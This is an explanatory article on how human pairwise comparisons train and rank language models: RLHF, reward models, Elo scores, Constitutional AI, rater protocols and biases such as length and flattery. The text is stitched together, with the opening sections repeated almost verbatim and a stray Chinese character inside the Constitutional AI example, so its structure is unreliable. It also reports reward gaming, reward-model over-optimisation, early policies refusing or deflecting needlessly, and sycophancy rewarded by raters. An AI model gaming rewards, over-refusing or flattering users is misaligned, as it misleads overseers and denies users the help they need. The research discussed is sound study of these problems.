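# Human Preference Evaluation in Language Model Post-Training: Elo Scores, Reward-Model Agreement and the Constitutional AI Papers

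## Where human judgement enters the training of a language model

Human preference evaluation measures chat models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, by having a person write a message and pick the better of two responses. Each judgement is called a pairwise comparison, and the person who makes it is a rater, or a "crowdworker" if the developer hired them through an online platform. Developers collect these comparisons by the tens of thousands. They can use this kind of comparison to train a model, check the software that trains it, or decide which of several finished models is best. To rank finished models, developers usually convert the comparisons into Elo scores, which give each model one number on a scale that comes from chess. The gap between two models' scores predicts how often raters will prefer one to the other.

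Language models are trained on human judgements because nobody knows how to write a formula for a good answer. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert treats people's choices as a substitute for that formula.

### From pretrained model to assistant

In pretraining, a developer trains a language model on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Post-training turns this text predictor into a model that follows users' instructions. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, divides post-training into two phases: the model first learns to respond to instructions, then learns which responses people like.

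The standard recipe comes from Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Their team at OpenAI hired 40 contractors and turned the language model GPT-3 into an instruction-following model, InstructGPT, in three steps:

1. Contractors wrote model answers to prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. The training set held about 13,000 prompts.
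2. Contractors ranked several outputs for the same prompt, across 33,000 prompts. The team used the rankings to train a reward model, a separate model that gives any response a score and should give the higher score to the response a contractor would prefer.
3. The model in training, known as the policy, answered another 31,000 prompts. The reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusted the policy towards higher scores. No human labelled anything in this step.

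Steps 2 and 3 make up reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A developer can repeat them by collecting new comparisons on the improved policy and using them to train a new reward model. Bai, Jones and colleagues did this at Anthropic about once a week for roughly five weeks, as they report in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022).

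The method is older than chat models. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used it on Atari games and simulated robots, with people comparing video clips one or two seconds long. They fitted the reward model with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model in which the chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their two scores. For two responses with reward-model scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted chance that a rater picks A is

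$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Only the difference between scores matters, so a score of 3 means nothing on its own. Training adjusts the reward model to assign high probability to the choices people made.

In the reinforcement learning step the policy writes a response and receives its score as a reward. Many teams subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model:

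$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{RM}} - \lambda \, D_{\text{KL}}(\text{policy} \,\|\, \text{initial policy})$$

Here $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward-model score, $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's distribution of outputs has moved, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Bai and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.001 and suspected that the penalty was unnecessary, so nearly all of the training signal came from the reward model. Their policy trained on 137,000 prompts from the comparison data and another 369,000 that a language model had written, and no person chose between its answers during this training.

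Gaps in the reward model can lead a policy to learn the wrong behaviour. When Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play Pong using comparisons collected only at the start of training, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless identical volleys. The researchers concluded that people need to keep supplying comparisons while the policy changes.

By 2026 RLHF is one of several post-training methods. In mathematics and coding, developers can reward answers that pass an automatic check, which *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes as cheaper and less subjective. For open-ended tasks, some teams use rubrics, which split quality into explicit criteria that an AI judge assesses one at a time (*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, 2026). Direct preference optimisation keeps the comparisons but trains the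 policy on them directly, without a reward model. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF, an AI model supplies some or all of the labels. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest leading models is unknown. At Anthropic, at least, crowdworkers still do "preference selection", according to the company's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.

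### Why people compare and do not grade

A developer could instead ask raters to mark each response from 1 to 7, but the marks are only useful if each rater keeps the same standard all day and other raters share it. *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020), a study of dialogue systems, argues for comparison because a rater can choose between two dialogues without keeping a consistent standard across the whole set. Christiano and colleagues also chose comparisons because they found it much easier to get consistent comparisons from people than consistent scores. Contractors took three to five seconds over each comparison, and 900 comparisons, less than an hour's work, were enough to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips.

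That team also tested whether comparisons improve the learning itself, apart from being easier for people. They trained the reward model without a human, using either simulated comparisons or the true scores. Comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varied so widely. On Atari, neither format was consistently better. I therefore think the stronger argument for comparisons is that they are easier for people.

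## Where human judgement enters the training of a language model

Human preference evaluation measures chat models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, by asking people which of two answers they prefer. A person writes a message, sees two responses and picks the better one. This judgement is called a pairwise comparison, and the person who makes it is called a rater, or a "crowdworker" if the developer hired them through an online platform. Developers collect tens of thousands of these comparisons, and can use them to train a model, check the software that trains it, or decide which of several finished models is best. To compare finished models, they usually convert the comparisons into Elo scores, a system from chess that gives each model one number. The gap between two models' scores predicts how often raters will prefer one model's answers to the other's.

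Developers use human judgement to train language models because nobody knows how to write a formula for a good answer. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats people's choices as a substitute for that formula.

### From pretrained model to assistant

In pretraining, a developer trains a language model on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Post-training turns this text predictor into a model that follows a user's instructions. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, divides post-training into two phases, in which the model first learns to respond to instructions and then learns which responses people like.

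The standard recipe comes from Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Their team at OpenAI hired 40 contractors and turned the language model GPT-3 into an instruction-following model, InstructGPT, in three steps:

1. Contractors wrote example answers to prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. The training set held about 13,000 prompts.
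2. Contractors ranked several outputs for the same prompt, across 33,000 prompts. The team used the rankings to train a reward model, a separate model that gives any response a score and should score the response a contractor would prefer more highly.
3. The model in training, known as the policy, answered prompts from a third set of 31,000. The reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusted the policy towards higher scores. No human labelled anything in this step.

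Steps 2 and 3 make up reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A developer can repeat them by collecting new comparisons of the improved policy's outputs and using them to train a new reward model. Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic did this roughly once a week for about five weeks, as described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022).

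The method is older than chat models. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used it on Atari games and simulated robots, with people comparing video clips one or two seconds long. They fitted the reward model with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model in which the chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their two scores. For two responses with reward-model scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted chance that a rater picks A is

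$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The reward model scores each response, and the difference between two scores determines the predicted probability that a person will prefer one response to the other. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response 73%, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Because only the difference matters, a score of 3 means nothing on its own. Training adjusts the reward model so that it assigns high probability to the choices people made.

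In the reinforcement learning step the policy writes a response and receives its score as a reward. Bai and colleagues, following earlier work, subtracted a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model:

$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{RM}} - \lambda \, D_{\text{KL}}(\text{policy} \,\|\, \text{initial policy})$$

Here $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward-model score, $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's distribution of outputs has moved, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty for that movement. Bai and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.001 and suspected that they could have done without the penalty, so the reward-model score supplied nearly all of the training signal. Their policy trained on 137,000 prompts from the comparison data and another 369,000 written by a language model, far more than people could have judged one by one.

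Any gap in the reward model is dangerous. Christiano and colleagues saw this in the game Pong when they collected human comparisons only at the start of training. Some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long, repetitive volleys. The team concluded that people need to keep supplying comparisons as the policy changes.

By 2026, RLHF is one of several post-training methods. In mathematics and coding, developers can reward an answer that passes an automatic check, which *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes as cheaper and less subjective. For open-ended tasks, some teams use rubrics, which split quality into explicit criteria for an AI judge to assess, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains. Direct preference optimisation trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a reward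 model. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI model supplies some or all of the labels. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest leading models is unknown, but crowdworkers still do "preference selection" at Anthropic, according to the company's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.

### Why people compare and do not grade

A developer could instead ask raters to mark each response from 1 to 7, but the marks are only useful if each rater keeps the same standard all day and other raters share it. *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020), a study of dialogue systems, argues for comparisons because a rater can choose between two dialogues without keeping a consistent standard across the whole set. Christiano and colleagues gave much the same reason, having found it far easier to get consistent comparisons from people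 than consistent scores. Their contractors took three to five seconds per comparison. In a separate demonstration, the researchers themselves taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips in less than an hour, using 900 comparisons.

That team also tested whether comparisons improve learning, besides being easier for people. They trained the reward model without human input, using either simulated comparisons or the true scores. Comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varied so widely. On Atari, neither was consistently better. The general reason to use comparisons is therefore mainly that people find them easier.

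A comparison shows only which of two responses was judged better, and as Lambert points out, both may be wrong. Similarly, a model that wins 70% of its comparisons could be good, or could have a poor opponent. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), a study of AI judges, warns that grading responses singly can miss subtle differences, but that choosing between two can make the result more sensitive to their order and length. Choices can also be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of scores can reproduce that.

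*Peering Through Preferences* (2023) collected marks from 1 to 7 for responses shown one at a time and for responses shown side by side, then worked out which response each method favoured. The methods disagreed on 58% of 500 comparisons. Some of that may be ties, which a seven-point scale easily produces, but the paper's own explanation is that annotators attend to different qualities when they see two responses together. If so, the format of the question changes the answer, and a comparison is not simply a more accurate measure of a grade the rater already had in mind.

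### One choice, three uses

Suppose a tenant writes that her landlord has kept her deposit without explanation, and asks what she can do. Response A tells her to request an itemised list of deductions in writing, find her photographs from the day she moved out, and look up the small-claims procedure where she lives. Response B sympathises and suggests a lawyer. A rater picks Response A. How much that choice matters depends on where the developer uses it.

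The rater's choice of A can be used as a **training label**. Suppose the reward model currently scores A at 0.4 and B at 1.1, so the formula above gives A only a 33% chance of winning. Training on this comparison raises A's score relative to B's. Thousands of similar corrections could produce a reward model that favours concrete advice, or one that favours long answers, because A is also longer and the label doesn't record why the rater chose it.

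Human comparisons can be used to check the reward model. The developer keeps some comparisons out of training, then uses the trained reward model to score both responses in each one. The reward model is right when it gives the higher score to the response the person preferred, and its accuracy is the share of comparisons it gets right. Bai and colleagues set aside 5% of their comparisons in their standard split for this kind of test.

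Human judgement can also serve as a final test of the policy. For this use, it matters which snapshot, or saved copy, of the policy produced each response. Suppose response A came from a snapshot late in training and response B from an earlier one. If the rater prefers A, the later snapshot gets one win. With enough wins and losses, the developer can compute win rates and use them to calculate an Elo score for each snapshot.

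Only the final test measures how the policy now behaves. A reward model can do well on held-out comparisons and still misjudge the unusual responses that a policy learns to write because they score highly. The score then keeps rising after people have stopped preferring the results, which is called over-optimisation. Bai and colleagues describe having crowdworkers compare snapshots of the policy as the rigorous way to check for this, but also as slow and expensive, so developers rely on the reward model between these tests.

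In practice, these uses of human judgement overlap. Bai and colleagues added the comparisons they had gathered for testing models to their training data. Even when the data are kept strictly separate, similar people working from similar instructions often label the training data, provide the held-out choices used to check the reward model, and judge the final test, so their shared blind spots go undetected at all three stages. The Anthropic crowdworkers, for instance, did little fact-checking and often preferred responses containing web links that did not work. A reward model that learned from those choices to score dead links highly would look accurate on held-out choices by the same people, and a policy that produced dead links could win the final test.

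Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT on prompts from customers whose data they had not trained on, and brought in contractors who had produced no training labels. Their main contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to the GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time, give or take 3 points, and the new contractors preferred InstructGPT outputs at about the same rate. This is decent evidence that the model had not just learned the quirks of 40 people, but it does not rule out a mistake that most contractors would make. The team claimed alignment only with the preferences of a specific group, mostly its contractors and researchers.

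### Where Anthropic's Elo scores began

Anthropic was using human preferences to score assistants before it published any RLHF results. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) gave pretrained models a long prompt of 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful assistant. Contractors then chatted with two models at once and chose the more helpful and honest response at each turn. The researchers randomised which response appeared first and slowed the faster model to match the slower one, so that speed would not reveal which model was larger. They collected about 6,000 comparisons and fitted an Elo score to each model, on a scale where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time.

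Elo scores rose linearly with the logarithm of model size from 197 million to 13 billion parameters, so each doubling in size added about the same number of points. The 52-billion-parameter model, however, scored little better than the 13-billion one. Askell and colleagues did not believe the two were equally capable. They blamed the contractors' brief instructions and incentive to finish quickly. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment had no better-trained group of raters to test it against. If it is right, Elo scores can stop rising while models are still improving, because the raters can no longer tell which response is better.

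### Constitutional AI

A year later, Anthropic used a model for part of the judging. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) started with a model trained by RLHF only to be helpful, and gave it prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. When asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, the model recommended an app. The researchers then instructed it to identify what was harmful in its response, and it wrote that the答 answer was an invasion of privacy and possibly illegal. They next told it to rewrite the answer, and the new version advised against the hacking. The team wrote 16 principles to guide these critiques and rewrites, called them the "constitution", and drew one at random for each round. They ran four rounds on each of 182,831 prompts; people had written 42,496 of these and a model had written the rest. Then they fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions,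 together with ordinary helpful answers to keep it useful.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two responses to each harmful prompt, and a separate model judged them in place of a human rater. This model received the conversation, both responses and a principle, such as an instruction to pick the less harmful response, as a multiple-choice question. The researchers used the probability it gave each option as the label, so a label could be a 70–30 split instead of the single choice a human would make. They then trained one reward model on these 182,831 AI-labelled comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human-labelled comparisons for helpfulness. The reinforcement learning then ran as in ordinary RLHF.

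Constitutional AI replaced human harmlessness labels in training with an AI model's judgements, but it still depended on people. People wrote the principles. Human choices about helpfulness had trained the model that wrote the critiques, and they supplied over 40% of the comparisons for the new reward model. Most importantly, the claim that the result was an improvement rested largely on crowdworkers choosing between two answers. To compare 24 snapshots from the different training runs, Bai and colleagues collected 10,274 crowdworker comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness, which they used to calculate the paper's Elo scores.

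## Designing the comparison test

Before a developer can calculate Elo scores, it must decide who compares the responses, what they discuss with the models, what question they answer, and what they do when they cannot choose. Each decision can change the scores. A well-documented example is the protocol that Bai and colleagues used for Anthropic's helpful and harmless assistant in April 2022. Their comparisons became a public dataset, HH-RLHF, which researchers were still analysing in 2026.

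Crowdworkers chatted with models on any topic and picked one of two responses at each turn. The conversation continued from the response they picked, and typically produced about four comparisons. Sometimes both responses came from the same model. To rank two models, the team had crowdworkers compare their responses, as in Anthropic's 2021 tests.

### Who judges

Bai and colleagues recruited US workers with a "Masters" qualification on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks. They also tried MTurk's general and international workers, whose data looked considerably worse in spot-checks. About 20 prolific workers produced roughly 80% of the early data. The team read these workers' conversations and kept those who wrote varied and sophisticated messages. Adding freelancers from the site Upwork brought the regular group to about 30.

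The team selected workers for their writing rather than the quality of their choices, because writing was easier to check and the team guessed that people who write well also judge well. The evidence for this guess is weak, since Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers' choices only about 63% of the time. But selecting for agreement could have removed the workers who raised the most difficult topics. When workers reviewed each other's conversations, those who often raised such topics tended to get lower agreement scores, because the responses were harder to choose between.

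A small regular group is easy to guide. The team talked to its workers daily on Slack and discussed difficult cases with them. But the scores reflect the tastes of only a few dozen people, and mostly those of the fastest workers. MTurk pays by the task, which encourages quick conversations. MTurk workers made up about half of the group but supplied 80–85% of its comparisons in a typical week.

The comparisons can instead come from ordinary users. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a chat application that occasionally asks users to compare the model they are talking to with a second, unidentified model. People who made fewer than 20 comparisons each account for 95.3% of the total, so no small group dominates. The users also ask about things they actually want to know. However, they are not representative of the public, since 88.6% have a college degree and their median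 age is 31. Only 4% of their prompts are reasoning tasks, so the ranking is weak evidence about which model reasons best.

Some tests need raters with particular knowledge. *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) compared 30 models in ten Indian languages, using raters from Karya, a data company that recruits across India with a focus on rural and marginalised communities. For legal work, *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recruited 51 practising lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. The lawyers' 242 hours of work, which included scoring documents against rubrics, were worth an estimated $48,500. At that price, few developers could afford tens of thousands of expert comparisons.

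### Live conversations and fixed prompts

In a live conversation, the rater knows what she wanted and can ask follow-up questions. Bai and colleagues chose dialogue because it is familiar to people and can include almost any text-based task. But ratings of live conversations are hard to check. The usual method is to give several raters the same items, some with answers the researchers have already agreed on. The team found this difficult to adapt to open-ended conversations, where topics, writing quality and the models kept changing.

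Fixed prompts make that check easy. Watts and colleagues used 20 prompts per language, written by native speakers: five on health, five on finance and ten on local culture. Every model answered the same prompts, and three people judged each pair of responses. With so few prompts, though, a model could rank highly because it happened to do well on those 20.

A developer can also choose prompts that make the models easier to tell apart. In *Which Prompts Make The Difference?*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) ranked prompts by how much two models' responses differed statistically, and showed raters the most different pairs first. The top 20% of prompts produced up to 54% fewer ties than a random sample. This saves money when the goal is to find the better model. It is less suitable for estimating how often users would notice a difference, because it leaves out the ordinary prompts on which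 both models do equally well.

Raters can only express a preference about something that differs between the responses, so the way a developer generates them also matters. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) studied this in seven datasets in *What's In My Human Feedback?*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that breaks the difference between two texts into a few features that people can name. Annotators for two of the datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, got the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and often differed in whether the model engaged with the question. In Community Alignment, one model wrote four answers with deliberately diverse values, and these differed more in content, such as whether they were optimistic or critical. PRISM is therefore much better for finding out how people react to refusals.

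### Asking about helpfulness and harm

Bai and colleagues collected helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons in separate tasks. In the helpfulness task, workers asked for assistance and picked the more helpful and honest response. In the harmlessness task, called red-teaming, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and picked the *more harmful* response.

It makes sense to compare responses on helpfulness and harmlessness separately. A reward model trained mainly on one kind of comparison did much worse than chance on the other, so the two qualities often conflict. If the team had asked only which response was better, each worker would have weighed helpfulness against harm in their own way, and no one could tell from the data how.

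Asking workers to choose the more harmful response caused a problem later. Suppose a worker asks for help with a bank robbery. Response A offers some tips and Response B refuses. The worker picks A and the conversation continues from there, so the data doesn't include what a model could have said after B to talk the person out of it. The team chose this design so that workers could fully explore how to trick the models. As a result, the data mostly showed what to avoid, and it had no examples of sophisticated answers to harmful requests after the first turn.

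A policy trained on such data can score well by saying that it can't answer. Some early policies went further and recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues reduced the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, and advised other developers to have workers pick the better response. But in early trials, workers sometimes got confused and made mistakes when they had to both provoke harmful behaviour and pick the least harmful response. Later that year, for *Constitutional AI*, Anthropic also told workers to penalise evasiveness.

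Another option is to ask two questions about the same pair. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), 100 university students compared an AI-written answer with a real one from an online platform. They said which looked more human and, separately, which they would rather like or endorse. This is cheaper than running two tasks, but one judgement may influence the other. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) included responses that a model had written for a different prompt. Raters correctly marked these as less relevant, but also as less factual, although the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. A bad overall impression seems to have lowered the factuality ratings.

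### Ties and weak preferences

The interface that Bai and colleagues built let workers say how strongly they preferred a response. The team instructed workers to choose a button near the middle if two responses were equally good or bad. It dropped comparisons with the weakest level of preference, both in training and when ranking models. It gave the rest equal weight, regardless of how strong the preference was.

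Dropping ties makes sense in training, where a guess would only add noise. It is more questionable in a final test, because a tie is evidence that two models are close. Suppose that in 100 comparisons model A wins 45, model B wins 35 and raters can't decide on 20. If the developer drops the ties, A wins 45 of 80, or 56%, a lead of about 44 Elo points. If each tie counts as half a win for each model, A has 55 of 100, and its lead falls to about 35 points.

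Ties are most common between nearly equal models, where the ranking is most uncertain. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare anonymous models, and found a median tie rate of 21.1% among such pairs. Including ties shrank some of the smallest leads further, but telling these models apart took thousands of judgements regardless of how the researchers counted ties.

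Many public rankings include ties. When ratings are updated after each vote, a draw usually lowers the higher-rated model's score and raises the other's (*Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, 2025). A tie also may not show whether both responses were excellent or both were useless. *CoArena* (2026), a system for evaluating AI agents, therefore records "both unacceptable" as a separate label, but counts it as half a win for each model in the ratings. That seems the best compromise, because it keeps the ranking simple and still lets the developer see how often both models failed.

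### Blinding, order and delay

In all of these tests, the developer should hide the models' names and vary which response appears first, in case raters favour one position. Boubdir and colleagues assigned the positions at random. Watts and colleagues had each model appear equally often in each position, and showed 10% of the pairs again with the order reversed to check for consistency.

Scale AI's users have already been talking to one of the two models, so they may recognise its style even when the names are hidden. The company included a term for this in its statistical model. It also lets users skip a comparison only before they see the responses. If they could skip afterwards, they could avoid the hard choices, and the remaining votes would make the models look further apart than they are.

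Speed can also reveal which model wrote a response. Anthropic had already slowed down faster models in its 2021 tests. Bai and colleagues had a harder problem with rejection sampling, in which a model writes several responses, often 16, and a reward model picks the one to show. The chosen response can't appear word by word as the model writes it, so when the team compared a model using rejection sampling with one that didn't, they showed both responses only once they were complete.

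### Why scores from different papers do not compare

When Bai and colleagues retested models much like those in Anthropic's 2021 paper, the Elo scores were closer together. They thought this was mainly because they had stopped using top-p sampling, which limits a model to its most probable next words. They had dropped it because their RLHF models gave better responses without it, but the change may have put the older models at a disadvantage.

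They offered two other possible reasons: the group of workers had changed, and the workers had got used to better models after talking mostly to RLHF models before the test. A rater who is used to good answers may see less difference between two poor ones. Because several things changed at once, nobody can say how much each contributed.

Formatting can also affect a model's ranking. Scale AI's interface displays Markdown, a simple notation for headings, bold text and lists, as formatted text. OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently produce Markdown through its programming interface, and Scale AI showed its output unchanged. When Scale AI corrected for Markdown alone, o3 rose from ninth place to fifth.

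With length and formatting held constant, Scale AI's users tended to prefer responses that took longer to load. The company suggests that people may associate a longer wait with deeper thought, though something else about the slower models could explain the preference. Correcting only for loading time moved the version of Claude Opus 4.1 that reasons at length before answering from second place to seventh.

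An Elo score therefore applies only to the test that produced it, with its particular raters, settings and interface. A model that leads its baseline by 150 points in one paper is not necessarily better than one that leads by 100 in another, even if the same company ran both tests.

### What raters reward besides quality

Hosking and colleagues made an early attempt to find out what overall ratings miss. One group of crowdworkers rated responses from 1 to 5, and another marked ten kinds of error in the same responses. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

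The researchers then used hidden instructions to make models write more or less assertively, and checked a subset of the responses themselves. Crowdworkers missed factual errors, and missed more of them when the response sounded confident. Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality ratings at 0.68, but this doesn't show that confidence caused the high ratings, since better responses may simply sound more confident. The comparison with the researchers' own error counts is stronger evidence, although it depends on those counts being accurate.

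More recent measurements come from much larger sets of comparisons. Length is strongly associated with winning. In Scale AI's data, a response 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won only 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Movva and colleagues held length constant and still found that Markdown formatting raised a response's win rate on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) by 19 percentage points. Refusing a request lowered it by 31 points. In HH-RLHF, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered it by 14 points. This fits the earlier finding about confidence, but the feature doesn't separate honest doubt from dodging the question, which raters have good reason to dislike.

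Raters may also favour responses that agree with the user. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) states that human annotators do this systematically. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated cases where the user was right from cases where the user was wrong, and reached a more limited conclusion. An AI grader, which matched human labels about 92% of the time in validation, scored how far each response endorsed the user's claims. The last column below covers only invalid moral or interpersonal claims. It gives the share of preferred responses that were more agreeable minus the share that were less agreeable.

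| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap on invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | −2.3 points |

The overall preference for agreement is modest, and some of it is appropriate because the user was right. The Chatbot Arena result for invalid moral claims is more worrying. Community Alignment shows almost no preference for agreement. The similarity of its responses does not fully explain this, because even among pairs that differed in agreeableness, raters picked the more agreeable response only about 52% of the time, compared with 59% in the other two datasets. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the annotation protocol matters, since Chatbot Arena visitors may vote for what they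 personally like, while Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries for a study of diverse values. If the protocol does matter, a developer can reduce flattery by changing who judges the responses and what instructions they get.

### Correcting for style

Public leaderboards now try to remove some of these effects statistically. In August 2024 Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the Bradley–Terry model. With length as the only style feature, the predicted chance that A beats B becomes

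$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma z)}}, \qquad z = \frac{\text{length}_A - \text{length}_B}{\text{length}_A + \text{length}_B}$$

Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the models' strengths, and $\gamma$ measures how much voters favour length. The fraction $z$ measures the length difference relative to the responses' combined length, so a 20-token gap gives $z = 0.02$ for responses of 520 and 500 tokens, but $z = 0.33$ for responses of 40 and 20 tokens. The regression estimates $\gamma$ and the strengths together from all the votes, so a model that wins mainly by writing more gets a lower $\beta$.

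The full version also included headers, bold text and lists. GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models under it, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose substantially. Length had by far the largest effect, and still did when LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji and emotional tone. The coefficient for length was 0.238, and no other feature's exceeded 0.043 in absolute value. Scale AI's combined correction for length, Markdown and loading time moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth.

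These corrections can go too far. A response may be longer because it includes a step the user needed, and the regression can't distinguish that from padding. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and say that settling it would require randomised trials. It is safest to read the corrected and uncorrected rankings together and treat any lead that appears in only one with caution.

Correcting for one bias may strengthen another. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that when developers stop a reward model from rewarding length, training can push the policy towards other features that the reward model scores highly. The most likely are agreement with the user and expressed confidence, which are harder to measure than length.

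### Work that is hard to check

Surface features may matter most when raters can't easily check the substance. Yang and colleagues tested this with legal documents. They had Claude Opus 4.6 respond to 30 realistic tasks at three levels of quality, using instructions that varied features such as depth and precision. Lawyers comparing two documents picked the higher-level one 66.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When they used detailed rubrics instead, the higher-level document scored higher only 54.2% of the time. Comparison was also faster, taking a median of 1.9 minutes per judgement against 4.7 for rubric scoring.

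The better documents were usually longer, so the researchers regenerated the weaker ones to reverse the length advantage and had returning lawyers judge 300 matched pairs. They estimated that length accounted for about 66% of the amount by which the lawyers' preference for the better document exceeded 50%. If that holds across the whole study, lawyers comparing documents of equal length would pick the better one only about 56% of the time.

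The estimate assumes that extra length helps a good document as much as reduced length hurts it. Length may also be part of quality in legal work, because a thorough answer has to cover exceptions. But two minutes is very little time to check a legal analysis, and Yang and colleagues accept that some of the speed may have come from shortcuts such as favouring the longer document.

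## Turning comparisons into Elo scores

A comparison test produces a count of wins and losses for each pair of models tested. Raw win rates are a poor way to rank the models because they depend on which opponents each model faced. Suppose raters prefer A to B in 120 of 200 comparisons and B to C in 11 of 20, and never compare A with C. B wins 91 of its 220 comparisons, or 41%, and C wins 9 of 20, or 45%. C has the higher win rate even though raters preferred B to C more often than not. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study of public model rankings, makes the same objection to averaging win rates.

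Elo scores take the opponent into account. If $D$ is A's score minus B's, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

The 400 is a chess convention. It makes a 400-point lead equal to odds of 10 to 1.

| A's lead in points | 0 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 300 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted win rate for A | 50.0% | 51.4% | 53.6% | 57.1% | 64.0% | 70.3% | 76.0% | 84.9% | 90.9% |

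The first 100 points of a lead add 14 percentage points to the win rate, but going from 300 to 400 adds only 6. Between close models, a percentage point of win rate is worth about 7 Elo points. To go the other way, from an observed win rate $p$ to a lead, the formula is

$$D = 400 \log_{10} \frac{p}{1-p}$$

### The same curve as the reward model

This is the Bradley–Terry model again, on a different scale. The reward-model formula uses powers of $e$ where the Elo formula uses powers of 10, and $10^{-D/400}$ is the same number as $e^{-D \ln 10/400}$. The two formulas therefore agree when

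$$D = \frac{400}{\ln 10}\,(r_A - r_B) \approx 174\,(r_A - r_B)$$

A lead of 1 in reward-model score is worth 174 Elo points, and a lead of 2 is worth 347.

Bai and colleagues give the same conversion in equation 2.1 of their April 2022 paper, but the win-rate formula beside it lacks the minus sign in the exponent. Taken literally, the formula gives a model with a 100-point lead a win rate of only 36%, so the difference in that equation has to be read as the opponent's lead. The missing sign looks like a notation error, since higher scores are better in the paper's charts and its formula for reward-model scores includes the minus sign.

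They also call win rates, Elo scores and reward-model scores conceptually interchangeable. That holds for a single pair of responses if the reward model's probabilities are accurate, but it can fail for averages over many prompts. Suppose policy A leads policy B by 4 units of reward-model score on half the prompts and trails by 2 on the other half. Its average lead is 1, which converts to 174 Elo points. But it would win 98% of comparisons on the first half and 12% on the second, for an overall win rate of 55%, which converts to a lead of only about 35 points. Multiplying a policy's average reward lead by 174 is therefore an unreliable way to estimate how often people prefer it.

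*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) describes ranking chatbots as estimation, since each model on a fixed list needs one score. A reward model instead has to predict scores for new responses, including ones that no rater has compared.

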